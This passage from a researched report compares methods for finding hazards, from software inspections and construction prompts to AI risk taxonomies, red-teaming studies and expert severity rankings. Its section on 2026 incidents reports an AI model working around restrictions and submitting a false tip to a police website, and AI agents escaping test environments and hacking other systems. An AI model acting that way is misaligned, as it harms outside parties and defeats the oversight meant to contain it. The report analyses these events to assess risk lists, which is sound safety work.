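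Ad hoc reviewers decided for themselves how to look for faults. Checklist reviewers worked through questions taken from industrial checklists, such as "Are all interfaces clearly defined?" On the remaining teams, each member followed a step-by-step procedure for a different class of fault: inconsistent data types, incorrect functions, or missing and ambiguous functions. For example, the reviewer assigned to incorrect functions checked the values written to each output and identified at least one function that used it. The researchers called these procedures "scenarios", a word that risk assessors use differently, to mean sequences of events.

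Porter and Votta, in *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*, repeated the experiment with 18 professional developers at the telecommunications company Lucent. On average, the student teams found 37% of the known faults with ad hoc review, 33% with the checklist and 51% with the procedures. The professionals found 26%, 16% and 38%, respectively. The students' difference between checklist and ad hoc review could be due to chance. The professionals did significantly worse with the checklist than with ad hoc review, although that result comes from only four reviews by each method.

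"Ad hoc" is a slightly misleading name, because every reviewer, including those in the ad hoc teams, received a taxonomy of faults with eight categories, such as "missing functionality" and "ambiguous information". The experiment shows that people who already had a taxonomy gained nothing from a list of more detailed questions but gained a good deal from instructions. It can't show whether a taxonomy is better than nothing, since no team worked without one.

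The procedures may not explain all of the improvement, because they also divided the work. Each member looked for a separate class of fault, while everyone on the other teams looked for every class. Three ad hoc reviewers who each took a few of the taxonomy's categories might have done just as well, but nobody tested that. A team that used the procedures in its first review also had to use them in its second, because the researchers feared that the training would affect how it worked without them. An unusually able team could therefore have raised the procedures' average twice.

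In the procedures' favour, Porter and his co-authors did find in 1995 that reviewers who used them were no worse than the others at spotting faults outside their assigned class. The procedures addressed only about half of the faults that the checklist covered, so they could easily have led reviewers to overlook the rest.

Both positive results come from the group that wrote the procedures. Lanubile and Visaggio (1997) ran an independent replication, *A Replicated Experiment to Assess Requirements Inspection Techniques*, using a kit of materials from the original researchers, and found no evidence that the procedures improved performance. They describe difficulties in applying the kit in their own setting, where people had different skills and a different working culture. That may explain the result, but a method that works only for people trained by its inventors is of limited use.

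In all three experiments, meetings added nothing overall. At Lucent, teams first noticed 5% of the known faults during the meeting, but left out 6.7% that a member had already found alone. Porter and Votta suggest that colleagues talked the finder out of reporting the fault, or that the finder forgot the details. These losses are another reason for the electricity distributor to save the list each person made before the first meeting.

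A later experiment on code review also found little benefit from a checklist. In an online test, 150 people, most of them with at least three years of professional experience, reviewed a code change. Asking them to pay attention to security made them about eight times as likely to detect a vulnerability. Also giving them a security checklist produced no further significant improvement, even when the researchers had tailored it to the vulnerabilities in that code.

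### Energy sources on building sites

Construction researchers have tested a much simpler aid, a list of ten forms of energy: gravity, motion, mechanical, electrical, pressure, temperature, chemical, biological, radiation and sound. The idea is that every injury involves contact with one of them. An electricity distributor's crew about to replace an insulator would probably think of "electrical" unprompted. "Gravity" might remind them of a wrench dropped from the pole, and "pressure" of the hydraulic hose on the lift truck.

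Workers searching without prompts miss almost all the hazards from some forms of energy. In *Hazard Recognition Patterns Demonstrated by Construction Workers*, Uddin, Albert and colleagues (2020) showed 287 workers from 57 American workplaces two photographs each of real building work and asked them to report the hazards. The workers had an average of 13 years in the industry. On average, they recognised just over 60% of the gravity hazards and 44% of the electrical ones, but only about 15% of those involving pressure, 8% of the chemical ones and 5% of those involving radiation.

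The experiment had no group that received prompts, and its answer key makes prompts based on energy categories look more useful. Seventeen safety professionals had listed the hazards in the photographs beforehand, using those categories as a guide. They were unlikely to list a hazard that the categories don't suggest, such as an exhausted crew, so participants would lose no marks for missing it. Some categories also had few examples: the photographs contained 46 gravity hazards but only five involving radiation.

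Albert, Hallowell and Kleiner (2013), in *Enhancing Construction Hazard Recognition and Communication with Energy-Based Cognitive Mnemonics*, tested the prompts on real sites with six crews. Before the trial, the crews identified and discussed an average of 38% of the hazards in their work. The programme raised recognition by 31%. The researchers introduced it to different crews at different times, a design called multiple baseline testing. If each crew improves only after it starts the programme, better weather or a new site manager is unlikely to be the cause.

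But the design can't separate the effects of the programme's parts. The crews also received a scheme for improving their safety meetings, developed with help from 14 experienced safety professionals, and any crew may look harder when researchers are counting. Albert, Hallowell and Kleiner (2014), in *Experimental field testing of a real-time construction hazard identification and transmission technique*, combined the prompts with a board on which crews recorded hazards while planning and during the work. Six crews on two American projects went from identifying 54% of hazards at the planning stage to 77%, and found another 6% once work had started.

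Some hazards, like that last 6%, become visible only when the job is under way. The starting figures of 38% and 54% show how much the site, the crew and the list of hazards used for scoring affect how well unaided search appears to work.

The wider programme also included a training tool. *Empirical measurement and improvement of hazard recognition skill* (2017) reports that the experiments covered three interventions, 103 workers and more than 3,000 hours of observation. The Construction Industry Institute's *Strategies for improving hazard recognition* reports significant improvements from the training at an oil-and-gas facility and a pulp plant. The institute paid for the research and publishes the tools, so it has an interest in good results. However, a lucky result at one site is unlikely to explain the improvements, because they appeared with different tools and at several sites.

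### Catalogues of security threats

People who assess computer security often work from a published catalogue of threats, much as an AI company might use the MIT repository. Researchers tested two such catalogues on plans for a remotely operated airport control tower, where controllers at another site watch the runway through cameras. One catalogue was specific to air traffic control, with 32 threats in 155 pages, and the other covered information technology in general, with 621 threats in about 2,500 pages.

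Outside experts from industry rated the quality of each person's or team's work on a scale from 1 to 5. A team could score well only if its threats were specific to the control tower. The researchers did not count threats, because anyone with a catalogue could copy as many as they liked. The same precaution is sensible for any test of a taxonomy that comes with ready-made hazards.

Labunets, Paci and Massacci (2015), in *Which Security Catalogue Is Better for Novices?*, gave the task to 18 master's students working in pairs. The students considered the specialised catalogue more useful, but the quality of their work did not differ. With only nine pairs, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. Every pair also had a catalogue, so the experiment did not compare structured search with unaided search.

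In *The role of catalogues of threats and security controls*, De Gramatica, Labunets and colleagues report an experiment with air traffic professionals in which people without security expertise who used a catalogue found threats of the same quality as security experts who worked without one. If true, this would help companies that can't hire enough experts. But the comparison involved groups of only six and five people, and when members of the research group later ran formal tests, they could establish neither a difference nor an equivalence.

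The comparison between security experts with and without a catalogue gave a clearer result. Those with one did significantly better, though this compared only four people with five. The catalogue's size may also have mattered. One professional in the group without catalogues saw people nearby get lost in the long catalogue and keep returning to the same two or three items.

### Structured methods against each other

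*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) compared STPA, a method for finding unsafe commands in a control diagram, with FMEA and fault trees. Three groups of seven students each used every method once, on the software for train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-warning system. They had two hours of training and up to two hours of work for each method. The researchers counted the safety requirements each group wrote, such as a rule about when the doors may open.

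STPA contributed an average of 44% of all the requirements reported for a system, FMEA 33% and fault trees 23%. These figures add up to 100%, so they are each method's share of the pooled lists. The paper calls them "recall", though that normally means the share of a known set that a search finds. Either no two methods ever produced the same requirement, or requirements that two methods produced were counted twice. The figures show that the STPA lists were about a third longer than the FMEA lists, but they don't show how many requirements all three methods missed.

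STPA also took longer, averaging 116 minutes against 94 for FMEA and 88 for fault trees. Per minute, its lead over FMEA shrinks to about 10%. But the STPA groups had almost used up their two hours, so more time might have helped them most. The variety of requirements is stronger evidence for STPA than the number, as it covered 70% of the types that the researchers distinguished, compared with 60% for FMEA and 30% for fault trees. However, the whole comparison is based on nine group lists.

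In the warfarin service that Potts and colleagues studied, the two-hour SWIFT session produced 61 risks and the six-hour FMEA session produced 72. SWIFT took much less time per risk, though the FMEA group also had to rate its failures. More importantly, the two lists had little overlap. Of the 61 SWIFT risks, 17 had a full match on the FMEA list, 11 had a partial match and 33 had none. Of the 72 FMEA risks, 42 had no match on the SWIFT list, and none of the 12 that the FMEA group considered most pressing had a full match.

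Potts and colleagues applied the capture–recapture formula to the two lists, counting a partial match as half, and estimated a total of about 190 risks. The groups had found roughly 110 between them. Even 190 may be too low because both groups worked from the same diagram of the service's tasks. The diagram covered only the service itself, but earlier investigations had found that the worst problems arose when patients moved between the service and others, such as their family doctors. Neither group said much about these moves, and neither mentioned needle safety, although the clinic takes blood samples.

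The FMEA group also began to discuss how well patients understood their treatment, but set the general question aside because it did not fit the steps of the process. A facilitator can prevent this loss by listing such points on a separate sheet and scheduling time to return to them.

Different people attended each session, so the methods don't account for all the differences between the lists. Potts and colleagues describe an earlier test by Nada Shebl's group in which two teams applied FMEA to the same hospital process. The teams mapped the process similarly but identified few of the same risks. Shebl, Franklin and Barber later had two hospital teams analyse the use of two antibiotics and compared the teams' findings with sources including the hospital's incident reports (*Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, 2012). Potts and colleagues cite this study as further evidence that such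 analyses match other records of risk poorly.

The method seems to influence the kind of hazard people find. When 42 software engineering students analysed an electronic patient record system, those who wrote "misuse cases", short accounts of how somebody could use the system wrongly, found more failures involving users than those who did an FMEA. An organisation that always uses one method will tend to miss the same kinds of hazard each time. Relying on one method is common in radiation therapy, at least. Of the 62 studies in *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy*, 49 used a single method, and FMEA was by far the most popular.

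### Yield in each experiment

The table summarizes the results. Percentages can't be compared across rows because the experiments used different methods to determine what there was to find.

| Task and participants | What the researchers measured | Comparison group | Structured method | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software requirements, 48 students | Share of known faults on the team's list | Ad hoc 37% | Checklist 33%; procedures 51% | The procedures also divided the work |
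| Software requirements, 18 professionals | The same | Ad hoc 26% | Checklist 16%; procedures 38% | Four reviews by each method |
| Software requirements, independent replication | The same kind of review | Ad hoc and checklist | No evidence that procedures did better | Difficulties in applying the original materials |
| Code review, 150 participants | Chance of detecting a vulnerability | A request to focus on security | No significant gain from adding a checklist | One online task |
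| Building work, six crews | Share of hazards identified and discussed | 38% before | 31% improvement with energy prompts | Combined with better safety meetings |
| Building work, six crews | The same | 54% before | 77% in planning with prompts and a board | The board may have helped more than the prompts |
| Control tower, security experts | Rated quality of threats | Five experts without a catalogue | Four with a catalogue did better | Nine people |
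| Control tower, 18 students | Rated quality of threats | General catalogue | No difference with a specialised one | Nobody worked without a catalogue |
| Transport software, 21 students | Share of all requirements reported | Fault trees 23%; FMEA 33% | STPA 44% | Nine lists, with no unaided group |
| Warfarin service, 10 staff | Number of risks | SWIFT 61 | FMEA 72 | FMEA had three times as long |

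In the experiments that included a less structured group, structured search usually found more, except in the checklist experiments and the failed replication. None of the experiments compared a group given a taxonomy of hazards with a group given only the same amount of time, which is the comparison that would matter most for the claims about AI taxonomies.

### Why instructions work better than topics

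Porter and Votta argue that a checklist isn't really systematic, because its questions are general and it offers no concrete way of answering them. A reviewer can answer "yes" to "Are all interfaces clearly defined?" after only glancing at the page. An instruction to identify a function that uses each output is harder to follow carelessly, because for each output the reviewer has to find either a function or a fault.

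The distributor could put "Is the network data up to date?" on a checklist. The IT manager would probably tick the box, knowing that the database updates automatically. A procedure could instead require the manager to find the source database for each item in a work order, write down the longest time a change can take to reach it, and list what could happen to the line in the meantime. The manager would have to write "forty minutes" next to "line status", and would then be very close to identifying the hazard of the worker on the live line.

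Whoever writes such a procedure must already suspect that old data could matter, so specific procedures tend to be narrow. HAZOP and STPA avoid some of this problem because their instructions are general. A team can apply "late", or "what if this order stops too soon?", to a function nobody has thought about before. A taxonomy heading also becomes more like an instruction if the assessor has to write a specific scenario under it.

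The energy prompts seem to contradict these results, because they are only a list of topics, yet crews that used them found many more hazards. The prompts probably helped by naming topics the workers had been ignoring. A crew that recognises only 8% of chemical hazards can improve a great deal when prompted to consider chemicals. Similarly, the code reviewers improved enormously once somebody mentioned security, but a list of security questions brought no detectable further gain. The software requirements reviewers all had the names of the fault categories from the start, so a checklist could add little.

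If this is right, listing a topic helps when people would otherwise have skipped it, and an instruction helps when they would have considered the topic too casually. The explanation fits every result in the table except the failed replication, but nobody designed an experiment to test it. For the distributor, the heading "privacy" would do little to help a team that includes a lawyer, while "physical harm" could greatly help a team that has only thought about emails and invoices.

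### What experience changes

In the software experiments, the procedures helped experienced professionals about as much as students, measured in percentage points. Students using the procedures scored 51%, compared with 35% for the ad hoc and checklist teams combined. For professionals, the figures were 38% and 21%. The professionals may have scored lower because the documents used a formal notation and the students were taking a course in formal methods, so practice with the material at hand may matter more than general experience.

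Experienced people also have predictable gaps in the hazards they notice. The construction workers had years on sites but overlooked most pressure, chemical and radiation hazards, and the mechanics in the fault-tree experiments missed much of what had been left out of a diagram of a car. People get better at seeing the hazards they meet often. A dispatcher with twenty years at the distributor has dealt with hundreds of fallen trees but has never seen an AI agent reissue a whole storm schedule in a minute.

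Experience seems to change how people use an aid. In interviews with the control-tower researchers, air traffic security professionals tended to want a catalogue after they had brainstormed, to check that they had forgotten nothing. Beginners are more likely to use it for ideas. Brainstorming first is probably better for both groups, because it reduces anchoring. A beginner's first list may be short, but it takes only twenty minutes to make.

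### Which results apply to AI

The findings about people's attention should carry over best to AI. Someone reviewing an AI system can also tick a vague question too quickly, ignore an unfamiliar topic or give up a good idea in a meeting. An AI developer can therefore have some confidence in the practices that follow from these findings: having reviewers search alone first, giving them different things to look for, and asking for a written product instead of a tick.

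A procedure that helps people read carefully may do much less for people who have to imagine a sequence of events, so the gains could be smaller in hazard identification. A reviewer who finds a fault in a 24- or 31-page requirements document can point to the line, but the distributor's worst hazard isn't in any single document. It depends on a database, a tired crew and a storm, and somebody has to imagine them together.

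The warfarin service is a closer match for the distributor's agent, because the staff had to imagine what could go wrong in a process they knew. Its results are also the least encouraging. The two structured sessions found few of the same problems, and the diagram they shared obscured problems at the service's boundary. The distributor would probably miss similar problems if it drew its own diagram and left out the company that supplies the agent. The developer of a general-purpose model can't draw such a diagram for all the model's uses.

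Most of the experiments also used material that didn't change during the search. The cruise-control document, for example, had the same 26 known faults in both rounds. An AI agent's hazards can change with each model update, so a high score may mean little a few months later. The building crews also faced changing hazards, and the board that let them add hazards during the work is worth copying. At the distributor, dispatchers and line workers could add entries to the hazard list whenever the agent did something odd.

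Scoring is the hardest part of these experiments to transfer to AI hazard identification. Porter's group could calculate the percentage of faults found because it had a fixed set of known faults, although that set included only those the researchers had noticed. Nobody has a complete list of the hazards of an AI system. Experts could draw one up, but if they used a taxonomy, people who searched with the same taxonomy would have an advantage, just as people using energy prompts would when scored against the key for the construction photographs. A fairer key would come from incidents and near misses that people recorded without any taxonomy in mind, or from experts who used several methods and did not know which ones the experiment was testing.

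## What lists of AI risks cover and miss

Nobody has a complete list of any AI system's hazards, so researchers usually score a list of AI risks by comparing it with other lists. They measure coverage, the share of a reference set's categories that the list mentions. Coverage differs from discovery, which is finding a hazard that the people responsible for the system did not already know about. A company could cover all 24 of the MIT repository's subdomains by copying them into its policy, without discovering any hazards. Most of the published evidence about AI risk lists concerns coverage.

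### How much one list covers

In the 65-document edition of their repository, Slattery and colleagues recorded which of 24 subdomains each source document mentioned. The average document mentioned eight. The narrowest mentioned one, and the broadest, a 2024 work by Gabriel and colleagues, mentioned 19.

The table lists the subdomains that documents mention most and least often. The last column, calculated from their figures, gives the chance that five documents picked at random all miss a subdomain. If a share *p* of documents mention the subdomain, that chance is (1 − *p*)⁵.

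| Subdomain | Documents that mention it | Chance that five documents all miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 63% | Under 1% |
| Loss of privacy | 59% | 1% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 57% | 1% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 25% | 24% |
| Competitive dynamics, such as a race between developers | 21% | 31% |
| Unequal performance across groups | 17% | 39% |
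| Pollution of the information ecosystem | 16% | 42% |
| Multi-agent risks | 5% | 77% |
| AI welfare and rights | 3% | 86% |

The same calculation for all 24 subdomains suggests that five random documents would together mention 19 or 20 of them, about as many as the broadest single document. The electricity distributor could fill most of the gaps in any one list by reading several, but it would probably still find nothing about its agent and a supplier's agent reacting to each other.

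Low coverage is sometimes reasonable. Someone who classifies the ways AI could end civilisation has little reason to mention speech recognition that works badly for some accents. Recording whether a document mentions a subdomain also doesn't measure how thoroughly the document covers it. Only about three of the 65 documents discuss multi-agent risks, yet those risks make up 3% of the repository's 1,612 entries, or nearly 50, so at least one of the three must cover them in detail.

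A more serious problem is that the reference set is made from published lists. When MIT's computer science and AI laboratory (CSAIL) announced the first edition in 2024, it had 23 subdomains. The average source covered 34% of them, and nearly a quarter of the sources covered less than 20%. Adding multi-agent risks as a 24th subdomain lowered the score of an unchanged list that mentioned eight subdomains from 35% to 33%. A list that mentioned all 23 original subdomains would have scored 100% in 2024 even though it omitted multi-agent risks. Because a hazard missing from every published list doesn't lower any list's score, coverage can only reveal omissions that another list has filled.

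### What laws and policies mention

Whether a risk counts as neglected also depends on whose documents one reads. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, worked with the MIT team to map over 1,000 laws, standards and other governance documents from its AGORA archive to the repository's subdomains, using a language model. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) describes the project.

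According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, the most widely covered subdomains were security vulnerabilities, governance failure, lack of capability or robustness, privacy, and lack of transparency. Those covered by the fewest documents were AI welfare, multi-agent risks, the economic and cultural devaluation of human effort, the centralisation of power, and environmental harm.

AI welfare and multi-agent risks are at the bottom of both rankings. Researchers do cover the other three. The centralisation of power appears in 41% of the repository's source documents, environmental harm in 38% and the devaluation of human effort in 35%. Legislators may find it easier to attach a duty to a data breach than to a gradual loss of respect for human work. The MIT team offers similar explanations, including how well a risk fits existing regulatory concepts. A distributor that took its headings from legislation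 would think much more about stolen customer data and the agent's reliability than about oil leaking from a transformer.

The ranking is approximate. Most of the archive consists of American documents in English, many of them federal proposals that never became law. The model also tended to mark risks as covered wherever a document used the language of governance. MIT's *AI Governance Map* warns readers not to rely on the high ranking of "governance failure", because the model misapplied the term. CSET reports that the pilot compared five language models with six human reviewers on only six documents.

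### What developers write and what goes wrong

*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) examined a July 2024 snapshot of 461,181 model cards that developers had published on Hugging Face. Of these, 64,116 had a section on risks, limitations or misuse, but in 52,983 of those the developer had not filled it in. Only 9,668 cards, about 2% of the total, described any risk.

GPT-4o then extracted the individual risks. Its output matched that of human readers 90% of the time on a sample of 50 cards. After the researchers merged duplicates, 2,863 risks remained. They compared the kinds of risk that developers mention with 967 entries from an early edition of the MIT repository and with 869 events from the AI Incident Database, a public collection based on news reports.

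| Kind of risk | Developers' mentions | Researchers' entries | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and toxic content, or failures of the AI system itself | 81% | About 40% | 51% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

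Some of the developers' entries describe details that no general taxonomy would contain, such as a model's poor performance on texts longer than 128 tokens (roughly 100 words). A developer can only learn such details by working with the model. Other entries, such as "makes mistakes", are too vague to be useful.

Rao and colleagues conclude that developers and researchers both tend to overlook malicious use and misinformation. The evidence is convincing for malicious use among developers, who give it 4% of their mentions although it accounts for 22% of incidents. It is weaker for researchers, who give it 17%. These shares also measure how much emphasis a risk gets rather than whether it was left out. A list with one good entry on fraud covers fraud, even if fraud causes most of the incidents, and 71% of the documents in the later edition of the MIT repository mention malicious use in some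 form.

Another weakness of the developers' column is that its 37,401 mentions include text copied from one card to another. These repeats are counted because the other two collections also contain repeats. But a developer who copies a card hasn't necessarily thought about its risks, and text from a popular card is counted many times.

Recorded incidents do not provide a fixed standard either. News reports favour sudden events over slow ones, and the mix changes quickly. In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, malicious actors account for 35% of all incidents and 57% of those from 2025. Of the 426 incidents in that domain, 329 involve fraud, scams or targeted manipulation. The tracker and Rao's group classified incidents separately, so the rise from 22% may partly reflect different methods. *Introducing the AI Risk Navigator* (Michaels, Saeri and Slattery, 2026) points out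 that the MIT data also assign each incident to a single domain, though many belong in several.

Rao's group suggests that developers use taxonomies as "cheatsheets" when they assess risks. That might well lead more of them to consider fraud, but the study can't show whether it would, because it describes what developers wrote without such help.

### Red-teaming with and without detailed instructions

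An experiment could show this by giving some people a structure and letting others search freely. The closest large comparison comes from red-teaming. *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) generated instructions for testers trying to make a Google language model break its content rules. Each instruction combined up to five elements: the rule to break, how aggressively to try, the kind of use to imitate, a topic of the tester's choice and, for hate speech and stereotypes, the group to target. For example, one tester might pose as someone looking for information and try mildly to draw out a stereotype about Black women, while another might try aggressively to get dangerous medical advice.

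The testers produced 8,360 conversations in January 2024. The researchers compared these with conversations from Anthropic's earlier red-teaming and an event at the hacker conference DEF CON, both of which gave testers more open-ended instructions. They also included real conversations that users had flagged because the model did something undesirable. They took at most 4,000 conversations from each source, used software to map them by similarity of meaning, and divided the map into 20 clusters.

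The structured conversations followed their instructions and mainly covered gender bias, racism and medical topics. Anthropic's testers focused on crime, malicious requests and sexual content, while those at DEF CON focused on passwords, personal data and the model's own training. Weidinger and colleagues conclude that open-ended instructions didn't produce broader coverage than structured ones.

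Their counts support that conclusion, but they don't show that structure widened the search. The three largest clusters contain 56% of STAR's structured conversations, 52% of Anthropic's and 43% of DEF CON's. By this simple measure, DEF CON's open-ended effort was the broadest. The researchers judged by eye, from the map, that STAR showed little clustering. The three efforts also used different testers and models and had different aims, so nobody can attribute the differences to the instructions alone.

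All three efforts missed much of what bothered real users. Two clusters, one on advice and recommendations and the other on software and image analysis, contain 44% of the conversations users flagged, but just over 1% of STAR's conversations and under 1% of each of the other two sets. This is partly because STAR's testers could not upload files. Users may also flag answers that are useless but not harmful. Even so, a company that tested only for the harms on its list would have learned little about the failures its customers were reporting.

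STAR's best result concerns combinations of race and gender. The model it tested was not significantly more likely to produce hate speech or stereotypes about any one race or gender. But a statistical model that included pairs of race and gender fitted the results significantly better than one that treated them separately, and further analysis suggested that some groups of non-white women fared worse. The analysis was exploratory and covered only the two rules the researchers had chosen, but the structured search found a problem that testing each race and then each gender could easily have missed. This supports the aspect taxonomy's practice of examining pairs.

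Later work has mostly automated the search. Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026) describe software that looks for general categories of user request that make a model violate its intended character. Across seven models, it found rare violations with far fewer queries than a full deployment would need. The software produces the categories, so the study doesn't test whether giving people categories helps them. Faculty's *Beyond manual red teaming* reports a controlled comparison with seven biology experts, but the company was testing its own red-teaming software, not a taxonomy.

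No published trial appears to have assigned some assessors to identify an AI system's hazards with a taxonomy and others to identify the same system's hazards without one. Such a trial may exist in the large and fast-growing literature, but the papers presenting the main taxonomies don't cite one. The *Farsight* study is the closest, but it compared a document of harm categories with a software tool, not with an unaided search.

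### What reviewers thought of the aspect taxonomy

The published evidence for the aspect taxonomy consists of opinions. Wisakanto and colleagues asked experts in established risk assessment and in high-consequence fields to review their method, and revised it in response. They report that the reviewers particularly valued its ability to identify risks that cross the usual boundaries between assessments. The reviewers also liked that the method breaks scenarios into steps, records uncertainty in writing, and traces risks both forward from a property and backward from a harm. They thought that looking for harm from success as well as from failure addressed a critical blind spot.

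These are sensible reasons to try the method, and people who have assessed reactors or aircraft are well placed to notice an unworkable procedure. But the paper doesn't give the number of reviewers, their questions, or how many had completed an assessment. It also reports no hazard that a reviewer would have missed without the method. The developers sought the comments to improve their own product, and the workbook was still in initial user testing.

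The reviewers also asked for exercises to calibrate assessors before they begin, and for more guidance on individual aspects and threat modelling. These requests suggest that the reviewers expected assessors to apply the method inconsistently. Wisakanto's group says the workbook could support future studies of hazard coverage and consistency between assessors, measurements that are currently missing.

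### Three incidents from 2026

Events after a list's publication provide a way to check it without relying on other lists. A list has a place for an event if one of its headings clearly covers the event. It names the event if it describes something similar enough that a reader might have taken precautions against it. Naming is a much harder standard to meet, and a more useful one.

In July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* disclosed this in October, along with other unintended actions on real websites. In most cases, the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. The tip ended up as spam, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to coverage including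 *Fortune*'s *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*.

The second event took place at OpenAI, which tightened control of its research clusters after that summer's security incident involving Hugging Face. Reuters reported in December that OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed cases of AI agents escaping test environments and hacking other systems.

In the third, which involved no language-model developer, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways in November after several entered an area closed for construction and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no collisions or injuries, as *Fortune* reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*.

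| | MIT Domain Taxonomy, 2025 | Aspect taxonomy, 2025 | Developers' frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| False tip to the police | A place under false information or conflict with human goals; not named | A place under Tool Accessibility; not named | Not serious enough for Anthropic's thresholds; not named |
| Agents leave a test environment | A place under dangerous capabilities, which include cyberattack; not named | A place under Access Control; not named | Named by OpenAI in April 2025 |
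| Cars enter a closed road | A place under lack of capability or robustness; not named | A place under Bodily Structure, had anyone been hurt; not named | No place |

All three events fit under headings in both taxonomies, but this is weak evidence for the taxonomies because almost anything fits under broad headings. Nothing in the MIT definition of false information would have led Anthropic to ask what a model could submit to strangers' websites during a test. Individual entries in the repository may come closer, but an assessor who works from the headings would not see them. The aspect taxonomy's heading for tools seems a better prompt, since an assessor has to consider what the system can reach and at what level of access harm becomes possible. We can't know whether an assessor would have thought of a police tip line.

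The Causal Taxonomy's "pre-deployment" heading is more promising. The distributor's imaginary team used it to think of a trial run that sends real orders to suppliers, which is the same kind of mistake. But Haiku 4.5 was already on the market, and a strict assessor might have looked for harm from testing in unreleased models only. The MIT tracker classes just 2% of incidents as pre-deployment, so a team that took its examples from past incidents would have had little reason to spend much time on that heading.

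OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a developer's own list, was the only list that named one of the events. It warns about models that get past sandboxing. Here, a short list by people who knew the system was more specific than either taxonomy. The framework omits the closed road, which is reasonable because OpenAI doesn't make cars. Omitting the police tip is harder to excuse for frontier developers in general. OpenAI's 2026 definition of loss of control doesn't include a false report to the police among its crimes. An assessor who looked only for catastrophes would have had no reason to record the tip, although the same tendency to work around restrictions could do far more damage on a more sensitive website.

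Three events are far too few to estimate how often a taxonomy covers new incidents. A taxonomy that covers only 37% of new incidents would still cover all three about 5% of the time (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). These events also received wide attention, and none of them is a scam, the most common kind of incident on record.

A better test would draw incidents at random, for example from the 109 records that the AI Incident Database added between February and April 2026, which *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) surveys. Some describe older events, so the tester would have to discard any that happened before the lists came out. Two people could then separately match the remaining incidents to each list, using a rule written in advance for what counts as naming an event. To check whether they were matching too freely, the tester could mix in invented incidents that the lists clearly don't describe and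 count how many they matched anyway.

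## Whether the added hazards are the serious ones

A longer list of hazards protects people better only if some of the added hazards are serious. A simple count gives a wrong invoice the same weight as the death of a line worker, so a list could score well by naming most of next year's incidents and still leave out the worst danger. Researchers have counted hazards far more often than they have measured whether the added ones are serious.

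### Weighing lists instead of counting entries

Suppose two teams at the electricity distributor each list hazards of the repair agent. Somebody estimates each hazard's expected loss, the chance of the harm in a year multiplied by its cost. A fatal accident with a 1 in 50 chance and a cost of $5 million has an expected loss of $100,000 a year. List A contains that accident and five minor hazards with expected losses of $2,000 each. List B contains 20 different hazards with expected losses of $3,000 each.

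| | List A | List B |
|---|---|---|
| Number of hazards | 6 | 20 |
| Share of all 26 hazards | 23% | 77% |
| Total expected loss | $110,000 | $60,000 |
| Share of the combined expected loss | 65% | 35% |

List B is more than three times as long but covers only about half as much expected loss. Ordinary coverage would still favour it. To take severity into account, an assessor can calculate:

weighted coverage = expected loss from the listed hazards / expected loss from every hazard in the reference set

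Average severity is a poor way to compare lists. Ten more genuine hazards at $2,000 each would improve List A but cut its average from about $18,000 to about $8,000. Govers and colleagues compared mean severity, so their comparison has this weakness. When nobody can estimate the losses, independent raters can pick out the worst hazards and count how many each list contains. The SWIFT session at the London warfarin service would do badly on such a test, because it fully matched none of the FMEA group's most pressing risks. However, the FMEA group chose those risks itself, so they are not an independent standard.

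Weighted coverage also depends heavily on a few estimates. If the accident's expected loss were $50,000, both lists would cover $60,000 in expected losses. If it were $10,000, List A would cover a third as much as List B. Errors of that size are easy to make. In the live-line scenario, changing one assumption about tired crews raised the estimated probability of a death about ninefold.

### Judging the severity of harms without precedent

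The distributor can compare its estimate with decades of records of injured line workers, but nobody has such records for an AI system that helps one company take control of an economy. Assessors have to imagine the harm, estimate its size, and weigh deaths against financial losses, lost rights and damaged institutions.

Raters disagree even about more familiar harms, as they did in the *Farsight* trial. Höst and Lindholm found in a controlled experiment that engineering students differed over the importance of risks in software projects, and neither their study programme nor their role in a development course explained the differences. Ratings can also change with a person's frame of mind. In a series of experiments, IT project managers who were thinking concretely identified more risks and perceived a greater potential impact. A method that makes people think concretely might therefore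 produce a longer list with higher severity ratings, even if the added hazards are no worse than the rest.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) tried to rank AI risks by severity in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously over several rounds and read each other's reasons in between. The experts rated the MIT repository's 24 subdomains in late 2025. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030.

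On this scale, a harm was catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in financial loss, or something comparable, such as the global collapse of democracy. Treating the first two as equal implies that a life is worth $100,000, whereas US government agencies use figures above $10 million. A purely financial disaster can therefore reach the top level much more easily than a deadly one. Saeri's group first set the financial threshold at $10 billion and raised it after pilot tests with six experts. On the PRA for AI scale, a million deaths falls in only the fourth of six levels.

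Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds may not be equivalent. They also report that the experts disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe, the estimate that most affects a weighted comparison. The experts were specialists in AI risk who rated severity only within their own fields, and research on forecasting has found that such specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. The experts' percentages are useful as a record of what specialists believe, but they are not measured frequencies.

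### Highly ranked risks that companies leave out

The table lists the five risks with the highest mean severity in the Delphi study, alongside what companies write about them. In the "mitigations" scenario, companies and governments make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The column on developers covers the frontier safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon.

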